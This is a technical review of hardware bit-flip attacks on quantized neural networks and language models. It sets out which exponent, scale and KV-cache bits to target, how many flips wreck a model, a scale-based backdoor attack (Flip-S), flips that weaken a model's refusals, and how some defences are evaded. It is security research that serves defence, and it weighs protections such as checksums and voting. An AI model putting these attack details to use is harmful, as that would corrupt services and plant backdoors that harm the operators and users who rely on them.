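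### Measured damage

Abumandour flipped every bit of three small quantized networks, one at a time, and measured the accuracy after each flip. Most flips had almost no effect, but in a few short stretches of memory, a single flip could reduce accuracy to chance. Those stretches held the values kept at higher precision.

Abumandour and colleagues then measured how far such flips move the logits, the raw scores a network converts into probabilities. For each tensor, they flipped one random bit per trial and averaged the squared change in the logits over 200 trials. Across the six image and audio networks, a flip in the median bias tensor caused 65 to 12,000 times the squared change of a flip in the median 8-bit tensor, which means the logits moved roughly 8 to 110 times as far.

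Flips in wide (higher-precision) tensors also spread errors further through the network. In ResNet18, a flip in a wide tensor changed a median of 54% of the intermediate activations by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in an 8-bit tensor. The median accuracy loss was 75 points for wide tensors and zero for 8-bit tensors. In the four language models, flips in wide tensors reduced the ability to predict ordinary text more than flips in other tensors did.

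In tests, the full attack flipped random bits within the wide tensors until a model did no better than chance, with a limit of 32 flips for an image or audio network and 64 for a language model. At least 89.8% of runs succeeded on each of the six networks, and at least 81.5% on each of the four language models. Qwen2.5-1.5B was the hardest language model to ruin, with a median of 24 flips per successful run.

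These runs assume that every chosen bit flips, which real memory does not guarantee. The median also leaves out the runs that failed. The language models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In a larger model, wide normalization weights would make up a smaller share of the bits, so random flips would hit them less often. These experiments cannot show whether each hit would do as much damage.

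FP32's exponent bits may explain why the language models fail. If a normalization weight is below 2, flipping the top exponent bit, one of its 32 bits, can multiply it by 2^128. Sixty-four random flips in such weights would hit at least one top exponent bit in 87% of runs. If a single hit were enough to ruin the model, the median successful run would need about 18 flips. Both figures are close to the results for the hardest language model, so a single flip of a top exponent bit may have caused many of the successful runs. Weights between 2 and 4 are more exposed, because flipping any one of three exponent bits multiplies them by at least 65,536.

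The choice of tensor can matter more than the choice of bit. On four of the image and audio networks, Rakin and colleagues' search, which reads the weights and test data, needed 6 to 19 chosen flips. The median successful CoarseHammer run needed 2 to 4 without knowing any parameter values. Such knowledge could still help an attacker, since a search that also covered the higher-precision tensors might do even better. SBFA, a search-based attack on 8-bit language models, already includes floating-point biases and normalization weights.

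Storing weights at lower precision did not protect the models in these tests. On one language model, Llama-3.2-3B, the attack succeeded in 96% of runs in each of two GGUF formats, Q6_K and Q4_K_M, which store most weights in about 6 and 4 bits but leave the normalization weights unchanged. On 6-bit and 4-bit versions of ResNet8 and ResNet18, it succeeded in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs. Going from 6 bits to 4 made the attack slightly more successful on ResNet8 and slightly less on ResNet18, so these results don't clearly support the bias example's prediction that narrower weights make a model more vulnerable.

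In his earlier work, Abumandour could not reduce his version of ResNet-50 to chance accuracy with a practical number of flips, although a median of 21 flips reduced its accuracy by a tenth. In the later paper, a different ResNet50 reached chance after a median of 14 flips in the runs that succeeded. For GPT-2, an older language model, he made 20 flips in each of 50 trials and judged the output meaningless in 32 of them by reading it himself. This test was rough, but its result agrees with that of the later test.

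Abumandour and colleagues list several existing defences that miss these values because they check or reconstruct only the quantized weights. The designers of one assumed that biases and normalization parameters were too small for Rowhammer to hit precisely, but CoarseHammer can use almost any bit in the tensor, so it does not need to hit them precisely. Adding a standard defence that clips extreme activations did not change CoarseHammer's success rate on any of the six networks, because a pinned channel sits at the end of its normal range and its outputs look legitimate. Stricter limits for every channel lowered the success rate to 66.5% on ResNet50, but it stayed above 96% on the other five.

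The wide tensors are small, so protecting them takes little extra time or memory. Abumandour kept three copies of every wide value and had the software take a majority vote each time it read one. This added an average of 0.3% to the running time and at most 8.2% to the model's size. In his simulations with up to 32 flips, the share of runs that lost a tenth of their accuracy fell from 100% to 0.4% for the two most fragile networks. To defeat the vote, an attacker would have to corrupt the same bit in two copies, which is very hard when the flippable bits are scattered at random.

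### Scales

Corrupting a bias shifts one channel by a constant, while corrupting a scale multiplies every weight that uses it. An FP32 scale of 0.001 has the exponent bits 01110101. Flipping the top bit multiplies all of those weights by 2^128, flipping exponent bit 3 multiplies them by 256, and flipping bit 1 multiplies them by 4. The other five exponent flips shrink them. By choosing which bit of a scale to flip, an attacker can therefore either wreck part of a layer or change its influence by a modest factor.

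An integer scale has no exponent, but flipping one of its bits can still do serious damage. Accelerators like those Gongye and Fei describe divide a layer's results by a scale to fit them back into 8 bits. If that scale is 10, stored as an unsigned 8-bit integer, flipping its top bit makes it 138. The results are then about one-fourteenth of their correct size, and many round to zero.

Gongye and Fei say they were the first to show that flipping one bit in a scale can reduce a quantized network to random guessing. They flipped bits in saved model files and ran the damaged models on a real accelerator and on ordinary processors. Their exhaustive tests used a 5.8 KB network for handwritten digits, although they also examined scales in other models. Because they did not have to flip the bits by hammering memory, their results do not show how easily an attacker could cause such a flip.

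In formats that have a zero point, it is also shared. Bacellar and colleagues show that flipping one of its bits moves every weight in the layer by the same amount, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs, all near 0.5, and a scale of 0.001. Flipping the zero-point bit worth 64 moves every weight by 0.064 and every output by about 131. If the weight errors were the same size but had independent random signs, they would typically move an output by only about 2.

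Bacellar and colleagues ranked this kind of quantization above floating point because a random flip is very unlikely to hit a shared value. That reasoning is sound for the case they analyse, one scale per layer. The figures for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix with no zero points show that it weakens quickly as fewer weights share each scale.

| Arrangement | Share of bits in scales | Weights multiplied by one scale |
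|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights, one FP32 scale | 1 in 4.2 million | 16.8 million |
| 8-bit weights, one FP32 scale per channel | 1 in 1,025 | 4,096 |
| 8-bit weights, one FP16 scale per block of 32 | 1 in 17 | 32 |
| MXFP4 | 1 in 17 | 32 |
| NVFP4, block scales only | 1 in 9 | 16 |

In the block formats, it is no longer quite true that nearly all stored bits belong to weight codes. This may help explain why random flips ruined a language model in 12.5% of runs. If that model used an FP16 scale for every 32 weights, 64 random flips would hit the top exponent bit of some scale in about a fifth of runs, usually multiplying 32 weights by 65,536. Flipping random bits across a whole model cannot show whether the damage came from the scales or from rare harmful flips in the weight codes.

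*Your Scale Factors are My Weapon* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) describes Flip-S, an attack that uses scales to plant a backdoor rather than wreck the model. The backdoored model misclassifies any picture containing a certain trigger. Earlier backdoor attacks on quantized vision transformers (image classifiers built like language models) needed many flips, some less than 4 KB apart, which is impractical when flippable bits are so sparse. Flip-S searches for useful bits in the scales as well as the weights and keeps its flips at least 4 KB apart.

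With 50 flips, Flip-S succeeded over 90% of the time on all five models tested, while earlier methods typically stayed below 80%. It matched or beat the best earlier method with 8 to 20 times fewer flips. Changing a scale evidently has more effect per flip. But Flip-S must flip particular bits chosen by a search, so an attacker needs far more knowledge and control than for CoarseHammer. The experiments covered only image classifiers.

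### Scales in MXFP4 and NVFP4

Recent GPUs have built-in support for block formats. *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (Gupta, Prairie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual method sets each block's scale from its largest value, and proposes searching instead for a scale that gives smaller rounding errors. This would shift the figures below a little.

MXFP4 stores each block's power-of-two scale in 8 bits. Vasilev lists its range as 2^−127 to 2^127, with the code of eight 1s reserved for NaN. The scale has no sign or mantissa:

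scale = 2^(e − 127)

Each block of 32 weights in MXFP4 shares one 8-bit scale, which is an exponent like the exponent field of FP32 and BF16. Flipping a bit in an exponent can change a value by a large factor, and in MXFP4 that change applies to all 32 weights in the block.

If the largest weight in the block is 0.127, the scale is 2^−5, or 0.03125. The block stores that weight as 4, which represents 0.125. The scale's code is 122, or 01111010 in binary.

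| Scale bit | Stored value | Effect of a flip on all 32 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | × 2^128 |
| 6 | 1 | ÷ 2^64 |
| 5 | 1 | ÷ 2^32 |
| 4 | 1 | ÷ 65,536 |
| 3 | 1 | ÷ 256 |
| 2 | 0 | × 16 |
| 1 | 1 | ÷ 4 |
| 0 | 0 | × 2 |

Flipping bit 7 of the scale changes it from 0.125 to about 4 × 10^37, whereas the worst flip inside any 4-bit code in this block changes one weight by 0.25. Each of the four flips that shrink the scale the most reduces all 32 weights in the block to nearly zero, which may barely affect a big model. If the scale is exactly 1, its code is 127, and flipping bit 7 produces the NaN code, which makes every weight in the block NaN.

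MXFP4 data has one top scale bit in every 136 bits, while BF16 data has one top exponent bit in every 16. A random flip is therefore less likely to hit a top bit in MXFP4, but one that does corrupts all 32 weights that share the scale. Sixty-four random flips in MXFP4 data have a 38% chance of hitting at least one top scale bit, although a memory cell that can only flip from 1 to 0 could not increase the scale this way.

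NVFP4 gives each block of 16 weights an E4M3 scale and adds an FP32 scale for the whole tensor. Quantizers commonly set the tensor scale so that the block with the largest weight has a scale of 448, the largest E4M3 value. If that weight is 0.127, the tensor scale is 0.127 / (6 × 448), or about 0.000047, where 6 is the largest 4-bit value. A block whose largest weight is 0.03 then needs a scale of about 106, which E4M3 rounds to 104, with exponent bits 1101. The only exponent flip that increases this scale changes the 0 to a 1 and gives 416, which quadruples all 16 weights and raises the largest to about 0.12.

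With the tensor scale set this way, a bit flip that leaves a block scale finite cannot produce a weight larger in magnitude than 0.127, the largest in the tensor. Scaling protects FP8 weights in the same way. The protection would be much weaker if the tensor scale were 1, because the block with the largest weight would then need a block scale of about 0.02, and flipping that scale's top exponent bit would multiply the block's weights by 256.

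A single bit flip can still turn a block scale into NaN if the scale is one of seven positive E4M3 values (1.875, 30, 120, 240, 352, 416 and 448). Every tensor scaled in this way has at least one block that uses 448, so it has a bit that can turn 16 weights into NaN. Flipping the sign bit of a block scale reverses the sign of all 16 weights if the hardware reads that bit, but may do nothing if the hardware treats scales as unsigned.

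The tensor scale is stored in FP32, so it reintroduces that format's full vulnerability to bit flips. Flipping the scale's top exponent bit multiplies every weight in the tensor by 2^128. A random flip will almost never hit this bit, which is one of more than 75 million in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but an attacker who can target it could do this damage with a single flip.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a related format, block floating point, in which each block of values shares a power-of-two exponent and each value keeps only its own sign and mantissa. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied processors that use this format. The researchers injected random hardware faults into the on-chip memories and registers of a detailed chip design, and used a software simulator for the language models. In the parts that store and move data,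 mantissa faults rarely caused a failure, while exponent faults caused most of the damage. In the arithmetic units, exponent faults caused larger errors than in ordinary floating point, because one fault rescaled the whole block and the resulting errors added up.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the top mantissa bits matter inside the arithmetic units, so protecting only the shared exponent would not be enough there. All the language models they tested failed completely once the fault rate passed one in 100 million bits per inference. That rate isn't comparable with a count of flips in stored weights, because the faults occurred in the chip during computation. The study supports the arithmetic of shared exponents but doesn't demonstrate an attack, since no attacker chose the bits and Rowhammer targets DRAM rather than on-chip registers.

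No published bit-flip attack appears to target a language model stored in MXFP4 or NVFP4. The calculations above show how far one flip can move the weights, but nobody seems to have measured how that affects the model's answers. An attacker might not need to target the block scales. If an MXFP4 or NVFP4 model keeps its normalization weights in a wide format, as the Q4_K_M files do, those weights would give CoarseHammer the same kind of target.

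## Targets outside the stored weights: the KV cache and program code

A flip in any stored weight, including a normalization weight or a scale, affects every request until the operator reloads the model. An attacker can also flip bits in the intermediate results that the model holds in memory as it runs, or in the program that computes them. The target determines how long the damage lasts and which users it affects.

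| Corrupted data | How long it lasts | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| A stored weight | Until the operator reloads the model | Every request to the model |
| One request's KV cache | Until the request ends | That request |
| A shared prefix block | Until the server discards the block | Every request that reuses the block |
| Program code | Until the machine loads a fresh copy | Every model that runs the code |

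An attacker who wants to ruin a service would target the weights or the code, but one who wants a single fraudulent insurance claim approved might prefer to corrupt only that request, because a later check of the weights would find nothing wrong.

### What the KV cache holds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token it has read, each attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, and the KV cache stores them so that the model need not recompute them at every step. To process a new token, the layer compares it with all the stored keys, which gives each earlier token i an attention weight a_i. These weights add up to 1, and the layer uses them to mix the values:

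output = a_1 × v_1 + a_2 × v_2 + … + a_n × v_n

If a flip changes one entry of v_i, the matching entry of the output changes by a_i times as much. Suppose the token has an attention weight of 0.02 and the entry is 0.5. Flipping the sign bit changes the entry by 1 and the output by 0.02. In BF16, flipping the top exponent bit turns the entry into 1.7 × 10^38 and the output into about 3.4 × 10^36, which is far larger than anything else in the layer. A flip in a key acts less directly, by changing the attention weights. The cache attacks described here all target values.

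### Why the cache is wider than the weights

Many models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights quantize only the weights. The hardware expands each code to a 16-bit number before multiplying, so the keys and values come out in FP16 or BF16, and the server usually stores them in that format. Keys and values depend on the prompt, so the server would have to quantize them while the user waits, whereas developers can quantize weights once, in advance, and check the result. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) describes BF16 as the standard cache format in current serving systems. A model with 4-bit weights can therefore still have a cache with all the dangerous exponent bits of BF16.

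An FP8 or integer cache would limit the worst errors, as those formats do for weights, but its scales would also become targets. The limit could be looser than for weights, because the server may have to set a scale before computing the values for later tokens, and any headroom it leaves for larger values also allows larger errors from a flip. These are predictions from the arithmetic, since Yamamoto and Matsuura did not test FP8 or INT4 caches.

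### CacheTrap: one flip in one request

In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) flipped a single bit in an FP16 KV cache to make a language model give an answer the attacker chose. They fine-tuned each of five open models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, on four sets of questions that have a short list of possible answers. For each answer, they searched the original public model for a cache entry where a flip would force that answer whatever the question. They then flipped a bit in the same entry in the fine-tuned model. For every answer, model and question set, this worked on at least 97% of test questions, and usually on all of them. Accuracy on other requests did not change, because no other request reads the corrupted entry.

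The CacheTrap paper describes an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights or the training data. In the experiments, however, the attacker had the public model from which the victim was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly, and in the one layer the researchers plotted, the same entries had the largest values before and after it. The results therefore show that vulnerable positions survive fine-tuning, but not that they would be the same in a model with the same architecture trained from scratch. CoarseHammer has passed a harder test of whether an attacker can succeed knowing only the architecture.

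The tasks also suited the attack, because a model that must pick one of four answers can be pushed into always picking the same one, whereas a flip of this size might produce gibberish in a model writing free text. The attack worked best on the last token of the prompt and less well on earlier ones. The flip had to happen while the model was processing the prompt, which took one of the models about 226 milliseconds for 512 tokens on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. The researchers put the time needed to cause a flip at 23 to 32 milliseconds.

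Al Nahian and colleagues also report a complete attack on the A6000 using a physical flip, but their description is inconsistent. The only repeatable flip they list is bit 0 of byte 135 in a memory row. In the byte order that GPUs use, this is the second-highest mantissa bit of an FP16 number, and flipping it changes the number by at most a quarter. They say the demonstration flipped bit 15, "the exponent MSB" (the top exponent bit), but bit 15 of an FP16 number is its sign. Their software results are strong, but readers can't rely on the physical attack until it is described more clearly.

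### A block that many requests share

Many applications put the same instructions, called a system prompt, before every user's message. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, computes the keys and values for those instructions once and lets every request read the same copy. It divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and finds each block by a hash, a short number computed from the tokens. The hash does not cover the stored keys and values, so if a bit flip corrupts them, the hash still matches and vLLM keeps using the block.

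Yamamoto and Matsuura measured the effect of one flip in such a block. They used software to flip bits at random places in the cached values of a 103-token system prompt, and compared Qwen3-8B's answers before and after. They ran 150 trials for each of the 16 bits in a BF16 number. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit, which changes a number by less than 1%, altered 20% of the answers. Flipping the top mantissa bit altered 43%, the sign bit 46%, and the top exponent bit 92%.

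For 13 of the 16 bits, the altered answers almost always remained coherent. In one answer, a suggestion to label an atom "Hydrogen" or "Helium" became "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen". Flips in the top three exponent bits caused almost all the garbled answers, and the highest of these bits caused 127 of the 176 trials in which the output collapsed. A user would notice such a collapse at once, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden would avoid those bits.

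The damage reached only requests that used the corrupted block. In 120 trials, Yamamoto and Matsuura also sent requests with a different system prompt, and none of those answers changed. They then sent 100 requests in a row through each of 240 corrupted caches, using two models, and the rate of altered answers did not fall. This is expected, because the model reads the same damaged numbers every time. The total harm depends mainly on how long the server keeps the block.

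### Changed answers and wrong answers

An altered answer can still be correct. In these tests the model always chose the most likely next token, so a small error changes the output only where two candidates are nearly tied. If their probabilities are 0.401 and 0.399, a tiny disturbance can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token. If it would have answered correctly without the error, it will usually still reach the same answer in different words.

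In a November follow-up, *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) measured how often the changes do harm. They flipped either the top mantissa bit (bit 6) or the sign bit (bit 15) at 30 random positions in a shared block and tried each flip on many requests. This gave 188,340 flip-request pairs, counting only requests the model answered correctly without a flip. The tasks included Python programming problems (MBPP+), multiple-choice reasoning questions (MMLU-Pro) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). The table gives the results for bit 6, and those for bit 15 were nearly the same.

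| Task | Changed, per 1,000 correct answers | Became wrong, per 1,000 correct answers | Share of changed answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 130 | 2.9 | 0.023 |
| MMLU-Pro | 640 | 38 | 0.060 |
| TriviaQA | 5.3 | 3.1 | 0.59 |

A flip rarely changes a TriviaQA answer, even though TriviaQA has the highest share in the last column. The chance that a flip makes a correct answer wrong is about the same on TriviaQA as on MBPP+, and about 12 times higher on MMLU-Pro. TriviaQA's share is probably high because its answers are only a few words long, so there is little to change except the answer itself, whereas a program can have different variable names and still work.

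Some of these figures need adjusting. On TriviaQA, the automatic scoring marked "Tamar River" wrong because the expected answer was "Tamar", and the share fell from 0.59 to 0.47 when the researchers checked the answers by hand. A simple format check would catch 303 of the 659 wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, because they lacked the tag that should mark the end of the answer. The MBPP+ figure is based on only 20 failures across four problems, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.062.

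Answers can also change without a flip, because a server processes requests in batches and the make-up of a batch slightly affects rounding. A different batch changed 11% of the MBPP+ answers, almost as many as a flip did, but made none of them wrong. On MMLU-Pro, it made 1.5% of answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flip. A flip may also turn a wrong answer right, which the study did not count, so the net loss of accuracy could be smaller than the table's figures.

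Nearly all the failures occurred on questions where the model was already unreliable. A question counted as fragile if any of 16 sampled answers was wrong. Fragile questions made up 11% of the TriviaQA cases and accounted for all 204 failures at bit 6. On MMLU-Pro they made up half the cases and accounted for 627 of the 659 failures. An operator can therefore estimate a service's exposure without flipping any bits, by sampling answers to typical requests, if those answers can be scored.

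In a fourth test, the system prompt told the model to refuse medical questions. Of the 30 flips at bit 6, 11 led the model to refuse and then make a medical claim anyway. All 11 failures came from two of the requests the researchers had written for the test, so they show that a flip can weaken a refusal but give little idea of how often.

An attacker who causes a flip of this kind can't choose which answers go wrong or what the wrong answers contain. But if a corrupted block served 10,000 requests that resembled MMLU-Pro questions and that the model would otherwise answer correctly, about 380 answers would be wrong. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite records from a large provider in which 99% of cached blocks were last reused within 97 seconds, while system-prompt blocks were reused for up to 20 hours.

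The researchers propose storing a checksum of each shared block and verifying it before each use. In their tests, this caught all 120 flips and did not measurably slow the model, but the tests ran one request at a time on a machine whose CPU and GPU share memory. Checking could take longer on a separate graphics card, because each block would have to be copied to the CPU. vLLM also has an optional setting that restricts sharing to one user or a group of users, which limits how many users a flip can affect. vLLM's maintainers declined the checksum patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. Their judgement is defensible for now, since nobody has yet shown a physical flip in a long-lived shared block.

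### Compiled models

The program that runs a model is also stored in memory. Some developers compile a network into machine code for a particular processor. The layers and their order then become instructions, and corrupting an instruction can break the calculation even if every weight is intact.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, searched 16 compiled networks, mostly image classifiers, for vulnerable code bits, where a single flip would ruin the network. On average, a random flip among the code bits they tested had about a 2% chance of doing so, whereas 100 random flips in the weights of the 8-bit ResNet-18 did almost nothing. Quantization changed the number of vulnerable bits but left thousands of them.

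| Network | Vulnerable code bits, full precision | Vulnerable code bits, quantized |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 8,091 (2.6%) | 15,846 (2.2%) |
| GoogLeNet | 23,136 (2.6%) | 11,588 (0.8%) |
| DenseNet121 | 35,109 (2.7%) | 13,944 (0.5%) |

Quantized ResNet50 has more vulnerable bits than the full-precision version because its code is more than twice as long. The quantized model needs extra instructions to convert numbers between formats.

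A bit flip in program code does damage by changing what the instructions do. In one case, a flip altered a comparison so that every thread (a part of the program running in parallel) exited as if there were no work to do. In another, a flip shifted the address for storing results by two bytes, so the program later read parts of two neighbouring numbers as one, and a value of about 0.69 became 170 million. The weights were intact in both cases, so a defence that checks only the weights would miss both flips.

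The attacker does not need the victim's weights. Networks with the same structure compile to much the same code, so an attacker can train substitutes on other data and look for bits that are vulnerable in all of them. About 70% of the bits that Chen and colleagues found this way also worked on the victim, so an attacker should need about 1.4 attempts on average. Their real attacks on DDR4 memory also averaged 1.4 attempts, with 1.4 to 1.6 for the three quantized networks. The attacker does need to know how the victim compiled the model, because other compiler settings produce different code.

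This physical evidence is stronger than that for most attacks on weights, but it comes from small image classifiers with ten output classes, running on an ordinary Intel processor. Chen and colleagues also tried to test language networks but found the compilers too immature.

### Shared libraries

Most models run through frameworks such as PyTorch rather than as compiled programs of their own. These frameworks leave matrix multiplication to a separate library, and several programs on a machine can share one copy of it in memory. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, attacked one such library, OpenBLAS. Their attack, FrameFlip, flips one bit in an instruction that chooses between branches of the code, so that the program takes the wrong one.

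FrameFlip requires no knowledge of the model, not even its architecture, but the attacker must know which framework the victim uses. The victim's program must also load the shared copy of the library instead of containing its own. The operating system keeps giving programs the corrupted copy until the machine restarts, so reloading or retraining the model does not help.

Li and colleagues tried the attack on ten image classifiers. The accuracy of three that sort photographs into 1,000 categories fell from 72–76% to 0.00%, and the other seven fell to chance or below. The researchers attribute the zeros to the broken instruction failing the same way every time. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that always gave the same answer would still score 0.1%. The researchers also tested 116 branch instructions one by one, and nine of them reduced all ten networks to roughly chance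 accuracy.

Li and colleagues tested a defence that runs a second, smaller network and compares its answers with the main network's. Both networks used the damaged library, so they disagreed constantly and the defence flagged almost every answer as faulty. The researchers count this as a failure because the defence could no longer tell good answers from bad, but an operator would surely notice that something was wrong, even without knowing what.

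The format of the weights can affect whether this attack works, because it can determine which library routine the model uses. FrameFlip corrupts a routine that multiplies floating-point numbers, and a quantized model may use a different one. Li and colleagues expect FBGEMM, a library for low-precision arithmetic, to be vulnerable in the same way, but they did not attack it. They also tested only models running on CPUs. Large language models usually run on GPUs. The demonstrated Rowhammer targets there include the page tables that map a program's addresses to physical memory, but the researchers did not explore attacks on GPU maths libraries.

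## What the attacker knows and wants, and how many flips it needs

FrameFlip corrupts a shared maths library and needs no knowledge of the model. An attacker who targets the weights instead has to find the few, among billions, that would matter if corrupted. The difficulty of that search depends on what the attacker knows, and the number of flips needed depends largely on what the attacker wants the model to do.

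### Four levels of knowledge

Most published attacks on language models assume the attacker has the model's exact weights and some inputs like those the victim handles. The attacker runs these inputs through a private copy of the model to compute gradients, which estimate how much the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. The attacker can also test flips on the copy before attacking the victim.

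Sample data for language models are easy to get. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used two simple questions written by another language model, and *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used four prompts. Made-up text is often enough, so an attacker who has only the weights is not much worse off than one who also has sample data.

Methods that use no real text tend to choose less damaging bits. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, flipped bits one at a time in three language models with 8-bit weights. Only one of the 192 bits picked by one data-free method lowered a model's accuracy by a tenth or more. A related data-free method found 25 such bits in 192 attempts, and the best method that used text found 127. These methods were mostly designed to pick bits that do damage together, so testing bits one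 at a time is a hard test for all of them.

At the next level down, the attacker lacks the victim's weights but has the public model from which the victim was fine-tuned, or another public model built on the same base. The CacheTrap experiments used an attacker of this kind. An attacker who knows only the architecture has no useful parameter values, and CoarseHammer does not require any.

### For and against the white-box assumption

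The best argument for assuming a white-box attacker is that many operators run open models exactly as they downloaded them, so anyone can get the same file. Finding which bits to flip also takes little compute. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) searched a model with 14 billion parameters in about 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue against assuming that the attacker has the weights and data. Companies guard the weights because training a large model can cost millions of dollars, and privacy rules often keep the fine-tuning data out of reach as well. They consider it more realistic that the attacker knows only the architecture, because developers describe their models in public documents. That is true of open models, but the companies behind the leading closed models generally don't publish layer sizes, so an outsider may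 not know even the architecture.

Fine-tuning a public model privately may not hide most of its weights from an attacker. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. If the operator keeps those matrices in a separate file, the original weights in memory still match the public ones. If the operator merges the matrices into the weights, or retrains every weight, the attacker's copy is out of date.

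Unknown quantization settings are a bigger obstacle, because the same weight can have different bits under different settings. In INT8 with a scale of 0.001, a weight of 0.04 has the code 40, or 00101000, and flipping the bit worth 64 raises the weight by 0.064. With a scale of 0.0005, its code is 80, or 01010000, and flipping the same bit lowers the weight by 0.032. The two flips would also need different kinds of memory cell, since the first goes from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 0. But an operator who downloads a ready-made quantized file has no secret settings, and most other operators probably use the defaults of a few popular libraries.

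The white-box assumption therefore suits an unmodified open model and is far-fetched for a closed one. Fine-tuned open models fall in between, and an attack on one depends on whether flipping the bits identified in a related model still works.

### Collapse to chance

An attacker who wants to wreck a model succeeds when its accuracy is no better than guessing, which is 25% on MMLU, where each question has four options, or 50% on SST-2, where the model classifies sentences as positive or negative. Researchers also report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 100 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 100 equally likely tokens.

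Many papers report accuracies far below chance, but this doesn't mean the model is more damaged than one that scores at chance. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that writes gibberish scores 0% if the scoring requires an exact answer, but about 25% if the scoring only compares the probabilities the model gives to the options.

Bit flips can also damage a model without lowering its accuracy much. Wang and colleagues found at least 14 bits in Llama-2-7B whose flips made the model give the same first token on more than half of the questions but reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth.

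GenBFA (2024) was an early sign that size doesn't protect a language model from bit-flip attacks. In GenBFA's main result, as reported in *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025), three flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 67.3% to 0%.

SBFA reduced the number of flips needed to one. Guo and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU and SST-2, giving 14 cases per setting. In BF16, one flip brought accuracy below chance in all 14. For the 8-bit versions, they used the bitsandbytes library, which leaves biases and normalization weights in floating point. When the search included those tensors as well as the 8-bit weights, one flip was again enough in all 14 cases.

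When the search could use only the 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 cases. Qwen3-4B needed three flips on SST-2, and Gemma3-12B needed five on MMLU and seven on SST-2. The researchers rightly consider the mixed setting more realistic, since a deployed model contains both kinds of tensor.

Quantization did remove most of the targets, though. The search tries out 100 promising bits at a time. On MMLU, between 8 and 53 of those bits could each ruin a BF16 model. When only the 8-bit weights could be attacked, the number fell to two bits in each of six models and none in Gemma3-12B. One target is enough for an attacker who can flip any bit, but an attacker limited to the weak cells of a real memory chip has a better chance with more targets.

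SBFA considers only flips that leave a weight between the smallest and largest values in its layer, so its results don't depend on the giant numbers that an exponent flip can produce. An error of ordinary size is enough if the attacker can choose exactly where it goes. This weakens the usual argument for quantization, which is that it limits the size of each error.

Flips chosen with MMLU questions also cut two BF16 models' scores to 0% on SST-2 and on school maths problems, and to 32% and 41% on an easier science test. In Llama-3.1-8B, many of the harmful bits were in a single matrix near the start of the network. When the researchers excluded that matrix from the search, they still found 18 bits elsewhere that could each ruin the model, so protecting that matrix alone would not be enough.

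These are the best results of three runs, scored on 100 questions. That should make little difference to a fall from 70% to zero, but a typical run could need more flips.

### Why 500 sign flips did so little

*How Vulnerable Are Large Language Models (LLMs) against Adversarial Bit-Flip Attacks?*, also from 2025, by Almalky, Zhou, Angizi and Rakin, seems to contradict SBFA. They flipped only the sign bits of floating-point weights and found that language models tolerated it well. According to Guo and colleagues, Qwen-1.8B still had 94% accuracy on SST-2 after 500 such flips. SBFA reduced the same model, also in FP32, to 0% accuracy with one flip.

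The two results are compatible because a sign flip changes a floating-point weight by only twice its magnitude. If the weight that matters most to the answer is small, flipping its sign has almost no effect. Suppose the weights in a layer range from −0.5 to 0.5 and an important one is 0.001. Flipping its sign changes it by 0.002. Flipping exponent bit 3 changes it to 0.256, which is a change about 130 times as large, and the new value is still within the layer's normal range.

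Another test by Guo and colleagues supports this explanation. They reran Rakin and colleagues' 2019 search on Qwen-1.8B, letting it flip any bit that kept the weight within its layer's range, and it needed 13 flips to reduce accuracy to 1%. Restricting flips to sign bits therefore seems to explain most of the gap between 500 flips and one, with SBFA's better choice of weights explaining the rest. When Guo and colleagues removed the range limit, the search crashed after four flips because numbers became too large to compute with, and accuracy was still 73%.

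Xu and colleagues found the same in a 4-bit floating-point format. Flipping the top bit of each chosen weight, which is the sign bit in that format, had no noticeable effect even after 500 flips. When they instead flipped whichever bit changed each weight the most, 40 flips were enough.

Sign flips can still do damage in integer formats, because flipping the top bit changes even a tiny weight by about the magnitude of the largest weight that shares its scale.

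### Wrong answers that look right

A model that produces gibberish will not stay in service for long, so SilentStriker aims for answers that are fluent but wrong. The attack succeeds if accuracy falls while the text still reads naturally. Xu and colleagues measured naturalness with perplexity and a score from 0 to 100 given by GPT-4o, another language model.

The attack used 50 flips on the INT8 versions of five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and 100 on the 4-bit versions. Accuracy fell to 12.6% or lower in every case across three sets of questions. In the INT8 version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 65.7% to 7.6%, while the naturalness score fell only from 66 to 63. When asked for the tallest mountain in the world, the damaged model answered Mauna Kea in Hawaii, which could pass for an ordinary mistake.

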